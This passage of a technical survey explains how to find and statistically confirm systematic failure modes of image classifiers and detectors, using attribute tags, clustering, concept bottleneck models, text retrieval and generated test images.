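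Adding a tag to a combination can raise or lower the error rate, but it can never increase the number of matching images. If only eight images have the tag "snow" and the minimum size is ten, the program can skip every combination that contains "snow". HiBug2 also builds larger combinations only from smaller ones it has kept. This made its search about 115 times faster than brute force for three attributes and 510 times faster for four. PRIME instead checks nearly every combination of up to four tags, one class at a time, which took under five minutes for 88,400 images.

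SWD uses SliceLine, an algorithm for tables of data that Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, designed to return the highest-scoring slices. The score of a slice S is

α(ē_S/ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1).

Here ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē the average error overall, n the number of images and |S| the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalises small slices, and α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score higher.

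In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the average error is 5.25% and a slice of 100 images has an error of 30%. With α = 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm use in most experiments, the reward is 0.95 × (30/5.25 − 1) ≈ 4.48 and the penalty is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so the score is −0.47. SliceLine would not return this slice, although its error rate is nearly six times the average. With α = 0.99, the score is 3.68.

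Rearranging the formula shows why. If a slice holds a share s of the images, its score is positive only when its share of all errors exceeds

(1 − α)/α + s(2α − 1)/α.

At α = 0.95, a slice with 1% of the images needs more than 6.2% of the errors. The example has 30 of 525, or 5.7%, so it does not qualify. At α = 0.5, a slice would need more than 100% of the errors, so the search always finds nothing, but the paper's pseudocode lists 0.5 as the default. Someone looking for rare failure modes should set α close to 1 and may also need to lower the minimum slice size, which is normally 1% of the data.

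The score also lets the program skip more combinations. Suppose the 400 night images contain 25 of the 525 errors, or 4.8%. No combination that includes "night" can contain more than 25 errors, and at α = 0.95 a slice needs at least 5.3% of all errors, so the program can skip every combination that includes "night". This shortcut never excludes a slice that belongs among the top results.

### Which combinations count as failure modes

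PRIME reports a combination of tags if it meets three conditions. It must cover a minimum number of images, typically 30 or 100. Accuracy on those images must be at least 30 points below the class average. Each tag must also be necessary, meaning that removing it raises accuracy by at least 10 points for a combination of two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

On Living17, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into 17 animal classes, PRIME found 132 failure modes. On images not used in the search, 86% of them still showed a drop in accuracy of at least 25 points. The descriptions therefore generalize well, though some overlap. For cats, for example, PRIME lists "tiger" with "walk" and "bengal tiger" with "walk" separately, both at 28.57% accuracy, and these are probably the same photographs.

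HiBug2 has looser conditions. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues counted any combination of three tags as a slice if it covered at least ten images and performance on them was 0.2 below the overall level. They report 1,086 such slices for a classifier of five kinds of bear and 11,357 for a small model that locates body joints. These are too many for anyone to read, and some must reflect the same problem.

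Some groups will also qualify by chance. If a model errs on 15% of all images, about 5% of random groups of ten images will contain four or more errors, which is enough to qualify.

Still, the worst slices can help in choosing extra training images. Chen and colleagues retrained the bear classifier with 500 extra images from its worst slices, and accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. With 500 random images instead, accuracy rose to 81.7%.

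### How tagging mistakes shrink a gap

Tags from CLIP or GPT are proxy labels, and wrong ones mix the groups being compared. Suppose half of all pedestrians wear dark clothes and half bright ones, and a detector misses 15% of the first group and 5% of the second. A tagger is right 85% of the time in both groups. Of the pedestrians it tags as dark, 85% really wear dark clothes, so the observed error rates are

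- tagged dark: 0.85 × 15% + 0.15 × 5% = 13.5%
- tagged bright: 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 15% = 6.5%.

The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7. In general, let p be the share of tagged images that really have the property, which is the tag's precision, and q the share of untagged images that really lack it. Then

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap.

In the example, p + q − 1 = 0.7.

Tagging errors distort the comparison much more when a property is rare. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 images show snow and the tagger is again right 85% of the time. It correctly tags 85 of the 100 snowy images but also tags 1,485 of the others, so p is only 5.4%. If the model errs on 30% of the snowy images and 5% of the rest, the observed error rates are 6.4% with the tag and 5.0% without it, which reduces a gap of 25 points to 1.3. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors hardly change a slice's average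 performance, but this is true only if wrong tags make up a small share of the slice.

Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse the calculation. If e₁ is the observed error on tagged images and e₀ the observed error on the rest, the true error on images with the property is

(q·e₁ − (1 − p)·e₀)/(p + q − 1).

For dark clothes this gives (0.85 × 13.5% − 0.15 × 6.5%)/0.7 = 15%, which is correct. When p + q is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information and the formula divides by nearly zero, so SWD discards the slice.

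The correction assumes that, within each true group, the model errs equally often on correctly and wrongly tagged images. Poor light can break this assumption by making a person in dark clothes hard both to detect and to describe. Suppose the detector misses 10% of the correctly tagged pedestrians in dark clothes and about 43% of the wrongly tagged ones, which still averages 15%. The observed rates become 9.25% for "dark" and 10.75% for "bright", so the "bright" group wrongly appears to have the higher miss rate. The correction then widens this false gap, giving 8.9% and 11.1%.

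Gannamaneni and colleagues found that independence does not always hold. Their full formula has terms for the dependence, but SWD leaves them out because estimating them takes a lot of human labelling. For combinations of attributes, SWD also assumes that mistakes on one attribute are independent of mistakes on another.

They tested the correction on CelebA, where human annotations give the true error rates. The model was a general-purpose classifier. The correct answer for every photograph was "person", which the model gave for 94.44% of them. Its worst slices all involved hats, probably because it often named the hat instead of the wearer. The table shows the four slices that SWD ranked highest.

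| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Over the top seven slices, the correction reduced the average gap between estimated and true error from 16 points to 10, but it overestimated the error in six of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider overestimates safer than underestimates. That is reasonable when choosing which slices to investigate, but a safety report should not present a corrected rate as a measurement. The correction also removed a misleading result. Without it, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, an attribute that CLIP tags poorly.

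The team estimated p and q on driving and railway images by checking 60 images per tag by hand. With a sample this small, a measured precision of 85% has a margin of error of about ±9 points. If p and q were both off by that much in the same direction, an observed gap of 7 points could mean a true gap anywhere from 8 to 13.5 points.

Some of the tags were inaccurate. Only 42% of the people CLIP tagged as young in the railway images were young, and it recognised bright clothing on only 30% of the brightly dressed pedestrians in BDD100k, a driving dataset. For a pedestrian detector tested on BDD100k, the worst of the top five slices had a corrected error of 22%, compared with 6% overall. A gap that large probably reflects a real weakness, but the tags are too unreliable to measure its size.

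### Failures that depend on relations between objects

Tags describe relations between objects badly. An image with the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" may show a bicycle behind a person or a person behind a bicycle. This matters most for object detectors, whose errors often depend on what is next to an object or in front of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Apple developed *GH-ESD*, first circulated as SliceLens. It replaces tags with full descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

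A language model proposes some of these hypotheses from a short description of the task. Others come from the data. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, describes regions in a sample of images, and the language model turns properties that recur in these descriptions into hypotheses.

The vision-language model then checks each hypothesis against each object. The prompt marks the object and asks whether the description fits. The program reads off z_yes and z_no, the raw scores that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no", and computes

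c = exp(z_yes)/(exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which runs from 0 (clearly no) to 1 (clearly yes).

If a hypothesis describes a real failure mode, the error rate should rise as the description fits better. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and fits a straight line to error against c within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in c. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

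Keeping only the steepest window makes a chance run of errors more likely to pass the slope test. A stricter version, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, did about as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 compared with 0.77 for the slope test.

No public benchmark had labelled error slices for individual objects, so Zhang and colleagues built one, GESD, from over 12,000 images. They collected the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Three researchers defined 42 slices from these errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. HiBug2's score did not change when it used the same language model as GH-ESD.

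GESD is cleaner than real data because its makers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Searching it therefore never requires separating failure modes from scattered errors.

GH-ESD also returned a much shorter list than HiBug2, with 102 hypotheses against 3,666 tag combinations. Of GH-ESD's hypotheses, 74% matched a defined slice, and together they covered 90% of the slices, compared with 36% and 71% for HiBug2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured their phrasing. The difference in length is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that judgement, and a shorter list takes less time to read.

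### Tracing errors to concepts inside the model

Tags from a helper model describe the image, but the model under test may not rely on the properties they name. CB-SLICE avoids this problem by requiring a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A user can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the answer changes.

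CB-SLICE starts with misclassified images. It sets each concept to "absent" and "present" in turn, measures how much the model's output changes, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect in each class. It then clusters the images by their predictions for those concepts, favouring clusters whose images share both true and predicted concepts. To describe a cluster, it overwrites concepts again and lists those that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

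In one cluster, a model had classified land birds as water birds. CB-SLICE linked the errors to the concept "medium size", which the model had predicted wrongly. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in that dataset are water birds. Water in the background was a less likely cause, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

In other clusters, the model predicts every listed concept correctly but still gives the wrong answer. The error then occurs in the step from concepts to answer, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. This distinction helps in choosing a repair, since more examples of a rare combination will not necessarily teach a model to judge size.

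Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with known error slices. The table gives precision-at-10 for models that learned the concepts before the answers.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
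| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE leads on three datasets and roughly ties with GEORGE on MetaShift, but the scores don't hold across test setups. Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, where Konforti and colleagues report 0.72. The two teams tested different models, and Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set so that most birds appear against their usual background, which leaves fewer examples of the failures.

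CB-SLICE needs images with complete and accurate concept labels and a model built around those concepts, so it can't be used directly on an ordinary classifier. A team could train a concept bottleneck model on the same data for diagnosis, but that model may make different errors from the one in use. Because CB-SLICE only clusters errors, someone still has to check how often the model is right on images with the same concepts.

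### Failures outside the vocabulary

A search over a list of attributes cannot find a failure whose cause is missing from the list. If a list for chest X-rays leaves out drains, the search will at best report some attribute that tends to occur with them. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SWD. How serious it is depends on where the list comes from.

| Method | Source of the vocabulary | What assigns the tags | A slice qualifies if |
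|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | Expert list | CLIP | SliceLine's score and the error rate are high enough |
| PRIME | Tagger's own vocabulary | Recognize Anything Model | Accuracy drops sharply and every tag is necessary |
| HiBug2 | GPT, prompted with the task and image pairs | GPT | Performance is well below average |
| GH-ESD | Language model and image descriptions | Vision-language model | Error rises with the fit |
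| CB-SLICE | Concept labels used in training | The model under test | Errors share a pattern of concepts |

Language models can easily widen the vocabulary, and GH-ESD's results suggest this works for everyday scenes. Hypotheses drawn only from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn only from image descriptions and 0.73 when the two sources were combined. General knowledge may help less with specialised images, because fewer people have written about what goes wrong with them.

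HiBug2 also predicts failures that the validation set does not contain, either by swapping a tag in a known slice for a similar one or by asking GPT which slices are likely to fail. Performance on the slices GPT suggested was 18% to 27% below overall performance, depending on the task. However, both techniques recombine tags already on the list, so they extend the search to new combinations but not new properties.

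None of this shows how many failures these methods cannot find, because GESD contains only slices that its three experts could put into words. If an X-ray classifier failed on images with an unusual balance of coarse and fine detail, that failure would not appear in such a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues accept that generated hypotheses may be incomplete. But a longer list adds more comparisons that can look bad by chance and more rare attributes, for which tagging mistakes matter most.

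Clustering can group images without a vocabulary, but its findings can be hard to use. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the CelebA classifier, the top slice had an error rate of 62% and contained 64% of the model's errors. The slice overlapped little with the five worst attribute combinations. Domino may have found a weakness outside the list or just grouped errors of many kinds, but its descriptions were too generic to tell which.

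The two approaches work better in sequence. After an attribute search, a user can cluster the errors that no reported slice explains and look at the images. If a cluster shares a visible property that is missing from the list, the user can add it, tag the images for it and run the search again.

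## Testing a suspected failure on fresh photographs

A search by clusters or attributes produces a list of slices on which the model under test erred often. Each slice is only a hypothesis about where the model fails. The worst of many slices looks bad partly by chance, and a slice full of genuine errors may not represent the kind of image its description names. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a helper model may have matched the wrong images to a description. Checking a hypothesis therefore requires testing the model on images that played no part in the search.

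### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a model errs on 10% of images of every kind, so it has no failure modes, and someone sorts 10,000 labelled images into 200 slices of 50. Each slice contains five errors on average. Any given slice has a 0.9% chance of containing 11 or more, but there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the 200 does, since 1 − (1 − 0.0094)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.85. The worst slice will typically contain 11 or 12 errors, an error rate of 22% to 24%. On 50 new images of the same kind as those in the worst slice, the model would make about five errors.

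Testing each slice for statistical significance can still produce false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a slice needs ten errors to count as significant, and about five of the 200 slices will have that many by chance. Even eight tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm, as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 slices, the threshold falls to 0.025% and a slice needs at least 15 errors to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a real failure mode with a 30% error rate would be flagged only about 55% of the time.

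The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported slices. It computes a p-value for each slice, which is the probability of seeing at least that many errors if the slice were ordinary. It then sorts the slices from lowest p-value to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 5%/200, and reports the first k slices. The threshold for the tenth slice is therefore 0.25%, which takes 13 errors to reach instead of 15. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds on this work to flag individual groups of people.

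Both corrections require knowing the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when a person keeps thinking of new slices to check. Slice Finder, a tool that Chung and colleagues built for tables of data, instead uses α-investing. This method starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and adds some back whenever a slice's result is statistically significant.

Correcting for the number of tests is not enough if an algorithm used the errors to form the slices, as Domino does. A separate confirmation set avoids this problem. In the example, this could mean labelling 50 new images for each of the ten worst slices. With only ten tests to correct for, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.5%, and a slice passes if the model makes at least 12 errors on its 50 images. A slice with a true error rate of 30% now passes 86% of the time, but this takes 500 extra labels.

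With enough images, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a model errs on 10% of 20,000 daytime images and 11% of 20,000 night images, the difference is almost certainly real, but few teams would call it a failure mode. It helps to decide before looking at the results how large a gap has to be. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) tests whether a group's gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.05, instead of whether it exceeds zero. Chung and colleagues require a minimum effect size as well as significance. Their measure is

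φ = √2 × (L_S − L_R)/√(σ_S² + σ_R²),

where L_S and L_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances. If each error counts as a loss of 1, error rates of 30% and 10% give √2 × 0.2/√(0.21 + 0.09) ≈ 0.52, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb.

A slice may still be a failure mode even if the test does not detect a gap. In experiments on tabular data, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in one group. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five examples and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved.

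The number of images can be planned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

images. That is 59 per group for 10% against 30%, but 196 for 10% against 20%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, cover several error measures and groups of unequal size. Unequal groups are common here, since ordinary stop signs are easier to find than snowy ones.

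### What people conclude from a slice

Someone usually has to look at a slice and say what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often these descriptions match a real failure mode. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on held-out images. For comparison, they made slices from randomly chosen errors to imitate scrolling through a model's mistakes. They used four slices from each method for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), 60 in all.

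Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described the group on which the model seemed to fail, and marked the images that fit their description. Three students saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they fit the description. They looked at the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. For 44 of them, they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 hypotheses to test.

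Of these hypotheses, 51% were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The same four researchers developed PlaneSpot, so bias toward their own method cannot explain Domino's lead. Simply looking through random mistakes still led to a correct hypothesis about a third of the time.

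Slices from Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe than random errors. On average, about 13 of the 20 images in a slice fit the student's description, compared with about 9 for random errors. But the number of fitting images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses from the two algorithms' slices, 60% were correct when at least 15 images fit, compared with 61% overall.

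Johnson and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that slice discovery methods may pick out only the misclassified members of a group, which matches the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues. For this reason, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses. Its tool, SemSlicer, is designed to find all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right.

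All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Even this count of agreement was generous, because a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent. It therefore makes sense to have several people describe a slice independently and to test each distinct description.

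The study covers one model, everyday objects and 15 students. A radiologist looking at X-rays might describe slices more accurately. The check was also imprecise. With 15 images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ±25 points, wider than the 20-point gap in question. The matching images also seem to come from the same test set as the slices, so some errors may have led to a hypothesis and then helped confirm it.

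The results also depended heavily on how Johnson and colleagues chose the images. They repeated the check in two other ways, and the share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%.

| How the check chose images | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fits to the description, against 100 best fits to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Best fits to the description, against all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
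| Images that fit the description better than the object's name, against all images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Text search tends to favour clear, typical views. The model recognised 88% of the 100 photographs that best fit "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Comparing easy images of a suspected slice with all images of the object can therefore hide a real gap. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same in every check, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

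### How to confirm a hypothesis

A team that suspects its model of missing stop signs in snow can test this with a few dozen photographs, as follows.

1. **Write down the hypothesis.** It should name one property, and another person should be able to decide whether a new image fits. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues reject "small tennis rackets" as ambiguous and suggest "tennis rackets designed for children". The team should also fix the minimum gap and the number of images at this point.
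2. **Retrieve candidates.** A joint image-text model ranks a collection of photographs by their fit to "a photo of a stop sign in snow". The collection should exclude the images that suggested the hypothesis, and near-duplicates should count only once.
3. **Label the candidates.** Someone goes down the list and keeps the images that fit, without seeing the model's answers. Borderline cases need a written rule. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
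4. **Compare with ordinary images of the same class.** The same kind of search, with the text "a photo of a stop sign", gives a fairer comparison than the accuracy on the original test set, which may contain harder or easier photographs.
5. **Look for counterexamples.** These are snowy stop signs that the model recognises, and signs without snow that it misses.

Suppose the model misses 14 of 40 snowy signs and 8 of 100 ordinary ones. The gap is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 43. If the team set a minimum gap of 10 points, the test confirms the hypothesis. If the minimum was 20, the result is inconclusive and the team needs more images.

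Counterexamples can show that a hypothesis is too broad. If the model recognises stop signs in snowy streets and misses only those with snow on the sign itself, the hypothesis should become "stop signs partly covered by snow". This new hypothesis needs to be tested on new images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should deliberately search for counterexamples, because most tools return images similar to those that already support the user's hypothesis.

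Sometimes there are too few photographs for a test, which is why Zhang and colleagues could not decide whether cars behind trees were a failure mode. Researchers can test on generated images, but then they have to check that the generator did not cause the errors.

### AdaVision turns the check into a search

Confirming one hypothesis at a time works only if someone already has a good hypothesis. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that helps a person refine a vague suspicion by searching LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web.

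The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching images. The model under test processes them, and the user marks some of its answers as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favouring those on which the model failed with high confidence, and averages their embeddings with random weights. It then combines the result, q_image, with the embedding of the topic, q_text:

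q = [sin((1 − λ)α)/sin α] × q_image + [sin(λα)/sin α] × q_text.

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program searches by text alone when λ = 1 and by the earlier images alone when λ = 0. For values in between, it returns images that fit the topic and resemble known failures.

To reduce labelling, AdaVision also trains two small classifiers for each topic. One predicts whether the model has passed or failed, and the other predicts whether an image is off-topic. Likely failures go to the top of the list, and the user can skip likely passes once the predictions seem reliable. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 generates new ones from prompts such as "List some unexpected places to see a stop sign".

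Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with graduate-level training to test a classifier, Google's commercial object detector or a captioning model. Each person spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and another with a basic text search, looking for topics with at least eight or ten failures. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision, and 28 of the 40 found at least one topic that met the threshold, compared with 16 using the text search. Participants also found that the Google detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

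The plain version lacked the adaptive search, the automatic labels and the topic suggestions, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The targets are also raw counts of failures, not divided by the number of images searched, so someone who looks through enough photographs will eventually find ten failures even if the model is usually right. Since AdaVision looks for failures on purpose, the images from a session can't be used to calculate an error rate.

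Gao and colleagues therefore measured error rates on new images. They took 30 topics from AdaVision sessions and 30 descriptions from each of two versions of Domino, covering six kinds of object. For each usable topic, they retrieved images by text alone and labelled the first 50 that fit, leaving out any that AdaVision users had already seen. Labelling 50 images for each of 30 topics takes 1,500 labels, far more than a user needs during the search. The table shows the average error rates for two classifiers.

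| Source of the topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Object name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, original descriptions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, descriptions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics came from sessions on ViT-H/14 but were even harder for ResNet-50. The failures also appeared outside LAION-5B. ViT-H/14 was right on 76.7% of matching images from Google Image Search, close to its 72.6% on LAION images.

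The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage because ImageNet's validation classes are small and ViT-H/14 gets most of their images right, which left Domino few errors to cluster. Even so, that model's error rate on Domino's topics was five to six times its rate on the object names alone. The descriptions were a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues excluded 62% of the original descriptions and 33% of those from the captioning model because they were nonsensical or named the wrong object. Other descriptions made sense but missed the cause of the errors. For example, the classifier failed on only 10% of new images of "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

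### Tools for exploring associations and detector errors

AdaVision needs a person to judge whether each answer is right. Slyman, Kahng and Lee, in *VLSlice*, study a different kind of behaviour, the associations that CLIP itself has learned between images and words. A user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific one, such as "a photo of a CEO". The program selects the images that best fit the plain caption and computes

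ΔC = (percentile rank for "CEO") − (percentile rank for "person")

for each. A photograph at the 60th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" has a ΔC of 0.3. The program then groups images that look alike and have similar values.

When a user has collected a set of images with a positive ΔC, VLSlice can also show counterexamples, which are similar-looking clusters with a negative ΔC. In one case, a set labelled "glasses" contained mostly men and had a positive ΔC, while a cluster of women with glasses had a negative ΔC. Without the second cluster, the user might have concluded that CLIP associates glasses in general with being a CEO.

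In a study, 22 participants used either VLSlice or a simple list sorted by ΔC. With VLSlice they collected more images (141 against 107 for people, and 211 against 87 for houses), and independent annotators found the sets more coherent. The number of relevant images missed did not differ significantly between the tools. Users of the simple list were fairly confident in their less coherent sets. A common mistake was labelling a set "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. The study did not check whether the participants' conclusions about CLIP were correct, and the results of Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherence is a poor substitute for that check.

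Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built *VISLIX*, which clusters an object detector's missed objects and false detections using embeddings of the object and its surroundings. A vision-language model and a language model then write an explanation for each error and each cluster. Users can edit the clusters or create their own by typing a description. Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried it for about half an hour each and generally liked it.

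One expert noticed snow in some images and searched for cars in snowy weather. After the expert adjusted the similarity threshold, the resulting slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. On all validation images, the detector's counts give a precision of about 0.80 and a recall of about 0.78.

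This evidence that snow causes failures is weaker than it looks, because the method favours that conclusion. The text search finds only errors, since correct detections have no explanations to search. VISLIX adds correct detections afterwards, but only if their embeddings lie close to those of the errors, so the slice may be missing snowy cars that the detector recognised easily. A fair test would collect all the snowy cars before counting the errors.

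The written explanations can also mislead. VISLIX's explanation for one slice was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog. VISLIX searches only the existing validation set, so it cannot provide fresh photographs to confirm an explanation.

### When the search misses the same images as the model

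Testing a suspected failure on photographs found by text search can underestimate the failure rate if the search tool and the model under test have the same weaknesses. Suppose 60 of 100 snowy stop signs are lightly dusted and 40 are heavily covered. The model misses 5% of the lightly dusted signs and 60% of the heavily covered ones, or 27% overall. If the search uses CLIP, and CLIP also struggles with heavily covered signs, it might return 54 of the lightly dusted signs but only 8 of the heavily covered ones. The model would miss about 12% of these 62 signs, less than half the true rate.

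The risk is greatest when the model under test is built on CLIP or, as in VLSlice, is CLIP itself. VLSlice first uses the model to select images that match the plain caption, so people whom the model fails to recognise as people may never appear. Slyman and colleagues warn users not to treat failing to find a bias as evidence that none exists.

Retrieving ordinary images in the same way corrects for some of this bias, but not reliably. For four of the five objects in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the model did better on the images that best fit the object's name than on all images of that object. For skis it did worse, scoring 62% on the best-fitting images and 74% on all of them. What CLIP searches for also matters. In a small test on five hypotheses, the model was right on 47% of matching images when CLIP searched for the description alone, but on only 30% when CLIP searched for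 images that fit the description better than the object's name. A person had checked that the images in both sets matched.

Gao and colleagues note that CLIP's search results also get worse when a description contains several relations, such as who is holding what, and that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images. If a search returns few matches, either the images are rare or the tool cannot find them.

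A team can reduce the bias by searching with several wordings and with a helper model unrelated to the one under test. Labelling a random sample of the class avoids text search, but it takes a lot of labelling when the slice is rare. Driving footage needs less, because a team can use the date, location and weather records to select drives on snowy days. The team can then label every stop sign in those drives, including those that neither model would have found.

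## Generating test images from text descriptions

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. It can supply test images that would be hard to collect, such as stop signs half covered by snow at night. The prompt also provides the correct answer, so nobody has to label the images.

The prompt has to mention a rare property to produce enough images of it. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to generate 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car". They then used CLIP to sort the images into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the images, compared with the 1% expected from an even spread. When they wrote each combination into the prompt equally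 often, every one made up at least 0.5%.

Generating test images from text requires deciding what to write in the prompts. The main methods for choosing prompts date from 2022 to 2024. Some base the descriptions on the model's errors, while others work through a list of attributes.

### Captioning the errors

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a search for failures that needs no list of attributes. The search used the text-to-image model Imagen and the captioning model Flamingo to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

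1. Imagen generates images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
2. The program keeps the errors and sorts them by the classifier's wrong answer, such as "bee". It can also group similar images to reduce the number of captions.
3. Flamingo captions the errors. Three hand-written examples show it how much detail to give, and every caption has to begin with the original prompt so that it still names the class. One caption adds that the background is blurred and green, that the fly is in focus and that it is on a yellow flower.
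4. Imagen generates new images from the caption, and the program measures the classifier's failure rate on them.
5. If this rate is above the baseline, the program shortens the caption. It tries each added sentence alone with the original prompt, then removes adjectives from the most promising one. This leaves "it is on a flower".

Let y be the class, z the added description and f(x) the classifier's answer for image x. The search has discovered a failure if

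P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

The left side is the failure rate on images generated from the class and the description, and the right side is the failure rate on images generated from the class alone. To study one confusion, such as flies misclassified as bees, a user replaces the condition f(x) ≠ y with f(x) = "bee" on both sides. Even a tiny excess satisfies the inequality, so a user needs enough images and a minimum gap between the two rates to call the result a failure mode.

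The table shows the results for three confusions. Wiles and colleagues counted an image as an error only if the correct class was not among the classifier's top three predictions. They generated images until they had 20 errors of the chosen kind.

| Confusion | Added description | Rate without it | Rate with it | Images generated without it | Images generated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat taken for snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 9.1 million | 625,000 |
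| Fly taken for bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 1.4 million | 2,800 |
| Crayfish taken for chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 4.3 million | 1,200 |

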